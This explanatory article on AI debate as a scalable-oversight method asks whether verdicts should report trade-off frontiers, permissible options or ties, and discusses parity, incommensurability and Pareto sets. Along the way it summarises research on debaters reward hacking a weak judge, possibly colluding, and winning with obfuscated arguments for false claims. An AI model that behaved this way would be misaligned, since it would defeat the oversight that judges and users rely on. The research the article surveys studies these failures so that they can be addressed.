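# Reporting trade-off frontiers, permissible options or ties instead of a single winner in AI debate

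## What does a single debate verdict assume about the options?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who is weaker than they are. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how to check AI systems' work on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a judge who could not find the flaw in an expert's answer alone might still recognise it once a rival expert pointed it out.

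In the standard design, a debate ends with a verdict naming one winner. That suits a question with one right answer, but on some questions of value, people can agree on every relevant fact and still find that no option is best. A debate on such a question could instead report a trade-off frontier, meaning all the options for which no rival is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It could also list the permissible options, which a person may choose without error, or declare a tie and give the reason. Any of these outputs would change what the user learns, and also what the debaters learn if developers use the verdict to train them.

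### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

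The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a model trained to predict their verdicts can replace them in most debates. Training then turns each verdict into a reward, a number that the debater learns to increase. The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model plays both Alice and Bob. This keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

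The case for debate depends on a hypothesis from Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The rules of AI debate allow both debaters to give the same answer. Unlike in a school debating contest, neither has to defend a position they think is wrong, so two strong debaters may well open with the same correct answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, says that the game can allow ties and that they would be common with strong play, since anyone who disagreed with a true statement would lose. Such a tie records that the debaters agree, so it is no evidence that two different answers are equally good.

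The mathematics of the proposal also has a single winner built in. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a function H that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input) and returns one bit, 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. In a two-move debate on a question q, Alice picks a statement x and Bob picks a reply y. Alice can force a win exactly when

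∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. More moves add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With a polynomial number of moves, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, while the judge alone could settle only those solvable in polynomial time.

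Newer theory still assumes a judge who gives one-bit answers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors in them or picks one to pursue, and this repeats until a human judges a single small claim. The paper models the human as an oracle that answers every query with 0 or 1. Such a judge can say whether a given option is acceptable, even when several are, but cannot answer "neither" when asked which of two options is better.

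### One verdict, two jobs

A debate verdict can be used to answer a user's question or to train the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used verdicts only to answer questions and trained no model. Across five experiments, 507 human participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, one true and one false, before and after AI systems argued about them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and decided alone, but it did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one statement. Because exactly one statement in each pair was true, requiring judges to choose one could not misrepresent the result.

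In the original proposal, the verdict is mainly used to train the model. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate or a judge. The user then sees only an answer from a model trained on many earlier verdicts.

A judge's output both trains the debaters and informs the user, and it can do one of these well while harming the other. Suppose a judge has no reason to prefer either of two answers and flips a coin to name the winner. Each debater's expected reward is half a point, the same as if the judge had declared a tie and split the point. For training, the coin flip only adds noise, but it misleads the user by presenting one answer as better. Declaring a tie may give the user the information they need, but debaters who can count on half a point for it have less reason to look for flaws in each other's answers. If both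 could gain at once, they might also collude, which is one reason Irving and colleagues want an adversarial game.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the question of where a user should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob leads at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply adds a fact the judge had overlooked, and the exchange ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

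They conclude from this that if the judge can rank pairs of destinations, perfect play in a two-round debate is enough to find the best one. If Alice names anything less than the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. In the 2019 paper's version of the story, the debate could likewise stop after the two opening answers if the judge can "reliably decide between these two destinations".

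Without this condition, the argument fails. Suppose the judge knows everything relevant about passports, flights and weather, and thinks Alaska and Bali are both better than anywhere else but neither is better than the other. The judge must still name a winner. If the rules favour Alice in such a case, both destinations are winning openings for her. If they favour Bob, she has no winning opening, because he can always name the other place. Either way, the winner is determined by the tie-breaking rule, and the user learns nothing about which destination is better.

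A judge's preferences can also fail to form a ranking because they are circular. A judge who prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska can decide every pair, but whichever option Alice names, Bob can win by naming the one the judge prefers to it. So the guarantee requires a judge who can decide every pair and whose decisions rank the options in a single order.

Naming a single winner when several options are acceptable may matter little for a holiday. A traveller who only wants somewhere to go and hears "Alaska" still gets a good trip, even if Bali was just as acceptable. It does harm when the user concludes that Bali was worse, or when other people have to live with the choice and would want to know that another option was equally acceptable.

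Irving and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty. They allow that Alice might argue that the two places are too dissimilar to compare. They also concede that someone could trust debate to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Their stated worry about moral questions is whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, which presupposes that there is a right view to move to. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* goes further and predicts that disagreement between people and between cultures about which actions are good will persist even after ideal reflection, with unlimited knowledge and time.

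### From verdict to reward

Rewards in debate can be graded. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could give Alice any score a between −1 and 1 and give Bob −a, so that a losing debater has less to gain from a wild gamble. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also uses graded rewards but obtains them differently. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

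In August 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, acts as the judge. It votes eight times, each time for Alice if it judges her final answer correct and for Bob if not. Alice's reward r is her share of the votes and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but the players have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. A single model learns both roles by self-play.

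Without Bob, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training went on, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge's performance held up for much longer. Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. A comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for matching the reference answer reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between that run and the one without Bob. The gain of about two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. The result also depended on capping the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a cap, his output grew long and he won on almost every problem.

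In this design, a four-to-four vote gives each side a reward of one half, as a tie would. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, that score means only that the judge is divided. On a question with no single best answer, the same score could also mean that the options are evenly balanced. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often conceded early in training but rarely did later, since his reward rose only as Alice's fell. Telling debaters to admit that a rival's option is just as good would probably work no better under the same rewards. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs permitting draws did no better than training without a critic, so changing the rewards may not solve the problem either.

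*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tests the narrower question of whether debate makes a weak judge's labels, which could serve as rewards, more accurate. The study did not train any models. A proposer answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. The debaters can both win or both lose, so the game is not zero-sum.

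Compared with a setting where the proposer argues alone, debate improved the judge's labels on three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference on the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 percentage points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) rewrote their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June, adding a mathematics setting and describing the condition for debate to help as a threshold in the judge's own capability.

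The evidence that debate yields good rewards comes from mathematics, code and logic, where a reference answer or a set of tests shows which side was right. Kenton and colleagues name "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like debate, but say their results may not hold for value judgements.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and excludes questions that involve value judgements. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, in this case an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The exclusion fits the rest of the argument, in which honesty means giving correct answers and the debaters' rewards depend on who the judge decides is right. But it may be hard to maintain, because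 the agent's tasks include helping staff to prioritise research directions, and a choice between a safer project and a more ambitious one can look a lot like a trade-off between values.

### Five policies for a scarce treatment

In a hypothetical case, a health service has too little of a treatment for everyone who needs it and must choose one of five allocation policies. Everyone agrees on the facts, including how each policy scores from 0 to 10 on medical benefit and on equality of access to the treatment. Higher scores are better on both criteria.

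| Policy | Benefit | Equal access |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 9.1 | 0 |

To get from two scores to one, a judge needs a weighting, a set of numbers saying how much each criterion counts. Let w be the weight on benefit, so that equal access gets the remaining 1 − w. The overall score of a policy is then

score = w × benefit + (1 − w) × equal access.

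With w = 0.6, for example, policy A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. Suppose that a reasonable judge may adopt any w from 0.4 to 0.7, which we call the permissible weightings. A point of benefit is then worth between two thirds of a point of equal access (at w = 0.4) and two and a third points (at w = 0.7).

The formula assumes that the two scales can be added. A step from 2 to 3 on equal access must count as much as a step from 8 to 9, and the rate of exchange between the criteria must stay the same however much of either a policy already provides. Someone who thinks that no amount of extra benefit can make up for very unequal access must reject the formula, whatever the range for w. Irving and colleagues describe a similar condition for debate itself. One debater can summarise many considerations and let the other challenge any one of them, which works perfectly when the considerations combine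 by a simple operation such as addition. They say it is unclear whether this gives the right result in general.

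## When is neither option better, and how does that differ from not knowing which is?

When a debate over policies A and C in the health-service case ends without a winner, the user cannot tell why from the result alone. The policies may be exactly as good as each other, or the judge may have failed to follow the argument. There are six common reasons, and each calls for a different report.

| Why the debate has no winner | What an accurate report would state | Would more debate help? |
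|---|---|---|
| The options are equal | A and C are equally good, so a slight improvement to either would make it the better one. | No. |
| The options are on a par or incomparable | Neither is better, and they are not equal. | It cannot produce a winner, but it may turn up a better option or a mistake in the scores. |
| The comparison is vague | "Better" is not precise enough to settle which policy is better. | No, unless people first agree on a more precise standard. |
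| The judge lacks information | One policy may well be better, and these are the facts that would show which. | Yes, if the debaters can supply the facts. |
| The argument has confused the judge or depends on unstable estimates | The argument did not settle the question, and nothing follows about the policies. | Only if a debater finds a simpler or sturdier argument. |
| People disagree | These people prefer A and those prefer C, for these reasons. | It can settle disputes about facts, but perhaps not disputes about values. |

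More than one reason can apply at once. A judge may lack information about two policies that would be on a par even if the judge knew all the facts.

### Testing for equality

The usual check for equality is the small-improvement test, which the philosophers Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz used in the 1980s. If A and C are equal, a slightly improved A must be better than C. If it is not, A and C were not equal.

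If the only permissible weighting is w = 0.5, A and C both score 5.5. Raising A's scores from (9, 2) to (9.2, 2.2) brings its weighted score to 5.7, so A wins, as it should if the two were equal before the change.

Now let w take any value from 0.4 to 0.7. The improved A beats C when

2.2 + 7w > 9 − 7w,

which means when w is above about 0.486. (For the original A, the threshold was 0.5.) A judge who adopts w = 0.6 prefers the improved A, but one who adopts 0.45 still prefers C. The improved A is better than the original under every weighting, by exactly 0.2 points, yet it is not better than C under every permissible one. So neither A nor C was better overall, and they were not equal.

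An improvement would have to be very large to settle the matter. Equal access counts most at w = 0.4, where C scores 6.2. Even with a perfect 10 for benefit, A would need more than 3.67 on equal access to beat C there.

The test can rule out equality but cannot prove it, because the improvement may be large enough to make one option better even if the two were not equal before. If the permissible weights ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, A and C would still not be equal, yet the improved A would beat C at every weight in that range.

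Options are not incommensurable just because they are judged on two very different criteria. B beats D on both benefit and equal access, so nobody needs to weigh benefit against access to choose between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar example. A shopper choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges may be indifferent or may have no settled preference, even though apples and oranges are equally different in both cases.

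### Four explanations of a failed test

Raz concludes from the test that A and C are incomparable, because neither is better, they are not equal, and on his view there is no other way for them to compare. A debate could then end in an explicit tie, as long as the tie was reported as incomparability and not as equality. It could also list both policies as permissible, since choosing either one would not mean rejecting a better one.

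Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". Andersson (2016) explains in *Parity and Comparability* that her case rests on three claims: there are items for which none of the three standard relations holds, these items are still comparable, and vagueness does not explain such cases.

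The claim that they are still comparable rests on what Chang calls the chaining argument. Policy D scores 4 on both criteria, and C beats it under every permissible weighting, so C and D are comparable. D's benefit score could then rise in tiny steps while its equal access score stays at 4. Chang holds that such a small change on one criterion cannot make comparable options incomparable. If so, D is still comparable with C when its benefit score reaches 7. By then D beats C under some permissible weightings and loses under others, so the two must be on a par.

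Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The steps that improve D may look harmless for the same reason. Chang anticipated this problem, but Elson argues that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

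Parity would justify reporting an explicit tie or a list of permissible options, but "permissible" needs careful definition. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible". According to Wang, Chang also thinks there is always something wrong with picking arbitrarily between options on a par, even when choosing a holiday. Wang disagrees about holidays. If Chang is right, a list should not imply that the user may choose by flipping a coin.

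In the same paper, Chang proves mathematically that intervals of value cannot represent parity. The health-service case illustrates a simple problem with intervals. Across the permissible weightings, A scores between 4.8 and 6.9 and C between 4.1 and 6.2. A judge who declared a tie because these ranges overlap would also have to declare one between A and the improved A, which scores between 5.0 and 7.1 and so overlaps even more with A. Yet the improved A is plainly better. The judge can avoid this mistake by comparing the options under one weighting at a time.

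John Broome thinks the word "better" is vague, as "bald" is. His argument starts at the edge of the zone in which neither option seems better. D becomes better than C under every permissible weighting once its benefit score reaches 9.5. Such a sharp line is hard to believe, so suppose that at 9.4 it is unclear whether D is better, though it is certainly false that C is. Broome holds that if it is false that C is better and not false that D is better, then D is better. D would then be better at 9.4, which contradicts the supposition that this was unclear. So a zone in which neither is better cannot have a blurred edge. Since the edge does seem blurred, Broome concludes that there is no such zone and that the whole region is vague.

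Defenders of incomparability or parity can reject his principle, and some critics have offered counterexamples to it. Also, if the vagueness depends on how people use the word "better", a change in usage could make one allocation policy better than another, which seems wrong.

On Broome's view, one policy is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which. A debate should therefore not end with the verdict that neither policy is better. It could still end with a list of the options that no rival clearly beats and an explanation that the standard used to compare them does not settle the choice.

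Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the view that every pair of goods has a definite ranking or is exactly equal, and that ignorance alone makes some pairs look incommensurable. In the health-service case, this would mean one weighting is correct, even if nobody can find out which. If it is 0.5, the improved D overtakes C at a single point, when its benefit score passes 7. With a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.7, there are two boundaries, because D stops being worse than C at about 4.1 but becomes better only above 9.5. Forrester argues that anyone who believes in this extra structure has to explain it. He also argues that only ignorance can explain some facts about which goods seem incommensurable.

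The usual reply is that some choices stay hard even when the chooser is no longer ignorant. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang supposes that the student could predict exactly how much he would help the war effort and how much his mother would suffer, and says the choice would still be hard. This persuasively suggests that the difficulty is not just ignorance of the consequences, but Forrester can answer that the student still does not know how the two goods compare. Wang calls Forrester's view a minority position and does not argue against it.

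The small-improvement test cannot settle this dispute. Someone who believes that one weighting is correct, but knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7, also cannot say whether the improved A beats C. On Forrester's view, a debate should report how likely each policy is to be better, and declare a tie only if the two are exactly equal. The options on a list would only be candidates for the best one, so choosing from it could still be a mistake.

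A debate can report something true without choosing between these accounts. It could report that A scores higher if benefit gets more than half the weight, that C does if benefit gets less, and that neither debater gave a good reason to narrow the range of 0.4 to 0.7. Supporters of all four accounts could accept that, although they would disagree about what the range represents.

### Why a 50% credence is not a tie

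A judge who cannot decide between policies A and C may put the probability that A is better at 50%. That credence, or degree of belief, is different from believing that the policies are evenly matched.

| | A is better | C is better | They are equal | They are on a par |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge still waiting for trial results | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge who has seen everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

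If the verdict allows only A and C, both judges may report an even split. The judge waiting for results thinks that one policy is better and that the trial will show which, while the other is certain that neither is better and has no results to wait for.

The difference also affects what the user should do. If a judge thinks that one weighting is correct and that every value from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, it should be about 67% confident that A is better, because two thirds of the range lies above 0.5. At the average weight of 0.55, A scores 5.85 and C scores 5.15, so a user who wants the highest expected score should choose A. If instead every weighting in the range is permissible, there is no unknown correct value to average over, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer A.

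Parity therefore need not produce an even split of votes. A judge model that picked a permissible weighting at random for each vote would choose A about two times in three. A reader could easily mistake this split for moderate confidence that A is better.

Wang considers whether a model's entropy could identify hard choices. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

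H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which gives 1 bit for a 50/50 split and about 0.47 bits for a 10/90 split. Wang's objection is that a model can be evenly split because it lacks information or because the options are equal, so high entropy does not show that they are incommensurable.

Adding more possible answers helps distinguish parity from uncertainty. Over the four answers in the table above, the judge who is sure of parity has an entropy of zero, while the judge waiting for results has an entropy of 1 bit. But the judge then has to know which answer to give, and Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably tell "incommensurable" from "equal" or "not sure". Wang also worries that relying on a few experts would be undemocratic.

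Records of past choices do not solve this either, because they look the same whether someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after further thought. If people could name only a winner, a judge model trained on their verdicts has no way to learn which ones were arbitrary.

Wang concludes that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurability. The argument is strongest for systems that choose by maximising a score, because a single score either ranks one option above the other or makes them equal. He accepts that a language model can call a choice hard and explain why, but he regards this as predicting what people would say. A good prediction might be enough for a user who only wants an accurate report, though Wang doubts that anyone could collect suitable training data on a large scale.

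A more practical check is to ask the judge which facts would change the verdict. A judge who can name a missing trial result probably lacks information. If the judge would give the same answer however the trial turned out, the options may be incommensurable. This is only a clue, because on Forrester's view the judge may lack knowledge about value, which no trial could supply.

### When the argument is the problem

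Sometimes a question has a clear answer but the debate fails to reach it. Suppose Alice claims a huge number is prime, although a quick standard test shows both debaters that it is not. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does, but finding a factor may take more computing power than anyone has. He cannot point to the mistake, and dividing the ranges further does not help.

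Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after running into it in experiments with human debaters. Reporting a tie here would be wrong, because the number is not prime and both debaters know it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until a human can judge one small claim directly. Alice earns reward only when Bob's estimates are off in the direction she named. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, Bob can rate every part as slightly doubtful, and Alice cannot reliably say where he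 is wrong.

The drawback is that an honest Alice can lose if her argument is unstable, meaning that small errors in its parts can overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

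An honest Alice who can answer every part correctly is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. Developers therefore have very little to train on when arguments are unstable.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even when her conclusion is true. This is deliberate, because the protocol cannot distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments are unstable. The user then gets no answer, since rejecting Alice's argument for a claim does not show that the claim is false. But the game is zero-sum, so Bob is still rewarded as if he had won. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the theorem behind these guarantees, which contained an error caused by the original definition of stability.

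An unstable argument is not evidence that two options are on a par. The debate over A and C could depend on one claim, that benefit deserves more than half the weight. If that claim has a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with the same probability, so ρ is 1 and the argument is stable. The difficulty appears only when the human has to judge the claim. This theory, too, allows only yes or no, and a judge who thinks weights above and below one half are both permissible cannot honestly give either answer.

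It is not known how often the protocol would return no answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) reports a proof that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence behind it, but leaves open whether most questions meet that condition. Barnes, commenting on the post, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Among other things, she hopes for a protocol that recognises when the debaters could not locate a flaw. Such a protocol could report that the argument had failed, so the user would not have to guess.

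In the first attempt to train models this way, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. The models did not learn to reason truthfully, and instead settled on strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Larger models might do better, but Guan and Hou argue that size is not the only cause and that training does not reliably lead models to the honest strategies the theory predicts. They also noticed that some debates in an untrained comparison seemed to have perfect estimates only because Bob gave no valid probability. Software that scores debates needs to record missing answers separately, or it may count them as successes.

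### Disagreement between people

A divided vote can look like parity even when nobody finds the choice hard. Suppose half the people consulted about the scarce treatment give benefit a weight of 0.65 and the other half give it 0.42. The first group scores A at 6.55 and C at 4.45, while the second scores A at 4.94 and C at 6.06. Everyone has a clear favourite, so reporting that they see the policies as on a par would be wrong about all of them. Averaging the weights would also mislead, because the average of 0.535 makes A the winner and hides that half the people prefer C.

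Conversely, Wang imagines a group of ethics experts who are all certain that no single set of weights is correct. They have no disagreement or doubt to resolve, but the choice is still hard.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately apply Chang's idea of parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where there is something for an AI system to learn, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard for it to learn. In the second case, they want the people affected to deliberate and to be able to object. That fits the health-service example, where someone has to set the range of permissible weightings and patients may reasonably want a say in it. But using "parity" for groups as well as individuals makes it harder to tell whether one judge finds the options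 on a par or several judges disagree.

It is an open question whether more argument can resolve a disagreement about basic values. *Deep Disagreement (Part 2)* (Ranalli and Lagewaard, 2022), a survey of philosophical work on such disputes, treats this as one of two central problems. Debate has a better chance when someone's weighting depends on a factual belief. For example, a person may give little weight to equal access because she expects the shortage to end within months, and she may change her mind if a debater shows that it will last for years.

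## What does a trade-off frontier tell the user, and what does it leave out?

People who disagree about how much weight to give benefit and equal access can still agree to reject policy D, because policy B is better on both. A trade-off frontier is the set of options left after rejecting every option that another beats in this way. Computing it doesn't require choosing weights, so a debate could produce a frontier even when the debaters can't agree on the weights.

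### Computing the frontier

Write xᵢ for the score of option X on criterion i, and yᵢ for the score of option Y. X dominates Y when

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every criterion i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one.

The frontier, or Pareto set, contains every option that no other option dominates. Two options with identical scores do not dominate each other, so both can be on it.

The simplest way to find the frontier is to compare every pair.

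1. Take an option and compare it with each of the others, one criterion at a time.
2. If another option dominates it, drop it and move on to the next.
3. If none does, put it on the frontier.

Among the five allocation policies, B beats D by one point on both criteria, so D is not on the frontier. In each of the other nine pairs, each policy is ahead on one criterion, so the frontier is A, B, C and E.

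Comparing n options on k criteria means checking n(n − 1)/2 pairs, with at most k scores to compare in each, so the work grows with the square of the number of options. For 100 options and three criteria, that is at most 14,850 comparisons, which takes a computer almost no time. The computer scientist Godfrey, who studies the same problem in databases, points out that a search can stop checking an option as soon as it finds one that dominates it. Options on the frontier take longer because the search has to check each one against every other option on the frontier.

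With two criteria, sorting is quicker. Sorted from most benefit to least, the policies are E, A, B, D and C, with equal-access scores of 0, 2, 5, 4 and 9. A policy is on the frontier if its equal-access score is higher than that of every policy before it. Only D fails this test, because its 4 is lower than B's 5. In a debate, most of the time and effort would go into getting the judge to accept the scores.

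The method uses only the order of the options on each criterion, so squaring every benefit score would leave the frontier unchanged. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to add benefit to equal access can therefore still accept the result, which is an advantage over a weighted score. But a list of the options on the frontier doesn't show how far apart they are. A useful report would also give the scores or the size of each step along the frontier.

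| Step | Change in benefit | Change in equal access | Equal access gained per point of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to A | −0.1 | +2 | 20 |
| A to B | −4 | +3 | 0.75 |
| B to C | −3 | +4 | 1.33 |

A user can see at once that moving from E to A loses almost no benefit, while moving any further towards equal access loses a good deal.

D is off the frontier only because B beats it on both criteria. None of A, C and E does, so D would return if a court ruled B unlawful. A user who might lose one of the options also needs to know which excluded options would then join the frontier.

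### Options that no weighting selects

Listing the winner at every possible weighting does not find the whole frontier, because it misses B. Both of B's scores are 5, so its overall score is 5 at every weight. A and C tie at 5.5 when w = 0.5, and moving w in either direction raises one of them. The better of A and C therefore always scores at least 5.5, so B never wins, either inside or outside the permissible range of 0.4 to 0.7.

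A plot with benefit on one axis and equal access on the other shows why. At every point on the straight line from A to C, the two scores add up to 11. B's scores add up to only 10, so it sits below that line. A weighting acts like a ruler held at a fixed angle and slid in from the top right corner, where both scores are high. The first policy the ruler touches wins, and at any angle it touches another policy before B.

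E wins at weights above about 0.952, where a point of benefit is worth at least 20 points of equal access. So a system that built its list by trying every weighting would include E, which few people would want, and leave out B.

If a weighted sum is the right way to compare the policies, leaving B out does no harm, since A or C scores higher whatever the weights. Tossing a coin between A and C also gives an average of 5.5 on each criterion, which is better than B on both. But after the toss the health service has either A or C, and each scores 2 on one of the criteria.

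The report should include B when people doubt the formula. If the law requires a score of at least 3 on each criterion, only B and D qualify, and B is the better of them. Or if each extra point is worth less than the one before, the judge might add up the square roots of the scores. With equal weights, B then scores 2.24, while A and C each score 2.21. B's lead is small and holds only for w between about 0.48 and 0.52, but it shows that B's failure came from the formula.

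B may also be a good compromise. In the earlier example of a divided public, half the people favoured A and the other half C. B scores 5 with both groups, so each prefers it to the other group's favourite, although supporters of C do so only slightly (5 against 4.94). If neither group can get its way, they might settle on B, but only if they know about it. A list restricted to policies that are best under some permissible weighting would leave B out.

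### Why a place on the frontier does not make a choice hard

Wang argues that people may still be able to rank the options on a frontier. His most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If one criterion is preventing atrocities and the other is enjoying cake, neither option dominates, so both are on the frontier even though the choice between them is easy.

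Options on a frontier can also be exactly equal in value. In Wang's example of the two baskets of apples and oranges, neither basket dominates the other, so the frontier is the same whether the shopper is indifferent between them or has no settled preference.

The health-service case contains a milder version of the cake example. E scores 0.1 higher than A on benefit but 2 lower on equal access. Its overall score is lower than A's at every permissible weight, by 0.53 points at w = 0.7 and by 1.16 at w = 0.4. A and C are much closer, and may be equal or on a par depending on which weightings are permissible. None of this changes the frontier, which contains A, C and E in every case.

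Wang does not regard this as a flaw in the method. Engineers use Pareto optimisation, which computes a frontier, mainly to remove dominated options before they choose by some other means. He objects that the later steps, often a weighted sum, cannot recover the missing distinction.

He makes the same criticism of a 2025 proposal by Buyl and colleagues about when an AI model may use its own discretion. They look for cases in which the model's principles conflict. But "get as many apples as possible" and "get as many oranges as possible" conflict whether the shopper is indifferent between the baskets or torn between them. So a conflict of principles is no better a sign of a hard choice than a frontier is.

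Wang's argument is convincing on this point, because whether two options are equal, on a par or far apart depends on how the criteria trade off against each other, and dominance doesn't depend on those trade-offs. A frontier alone therefore doesn't give the judge a reason to declare a tie, and the debaters also need to argue about which weightings are permissible.

### Adding criteria makes the frontier longer

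An option on the frontier beats each rival on at least one criterion, and adding more criteria does not change that. A new criterion therefore cannot remove an option from the frontier unless that option had the same scores as another, but it can easily bring a dominated option onto the frontier.

A simple model gives an idea of how fast this happens. Suppose n options get random scores on k criteria, and a score on one criterion carries no information about the others. Let M(n, k) be the average number of options on the frontier. With one criterion there is a single best option, so M(n, 1) = 1. For more criteria,

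M(n, k) = M(1, k − 1)/1 + M(2, k − 1)/2 + … + M(n, k − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking the options from best to worst on the last criterion. Only the options ranked above the i-th can dominate it. Since they already beat it on the last criterion, it is on the frontier exactly when none of them dominates it on the other k − 1. Among the first i options, an average of M(i, k − 1) are undominated on those k − 1 criteria, and each option is equally likely to be one of them. The i-th option therefore has a probability of M(i, k − 1)/i of being on the frontier, and the formula adds up these probabilities for all the options.

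With 100 options and two criteria, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Feeding each result back into the formula gives the rest.

| Number of criteria | Average number of 100 options on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) approximates the expected number of Pareto points among n options judged on k criteria as (ln n)^(k−1)/(k − 1)!, for fixed k and very large n. At n = 100 the approximation is too low (4.6 for two criteria and 10.6 for three), but it grows in a similar way to the exact value.

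Ilienko and Jin prove that, as the number of random options n grows, the dominated options disappear once the number of criteria k rises well above 2 log₂ n. One random option beats another on all k criteria with probability 1/2^k, so on average at most n(n − 1)/2^k options are dominated. This bound is about 1.2 for 100 options and 13 criteria. For five options and five criteria it is about 0.6, so a debate over five policies could easily end with all of them on the frontier.

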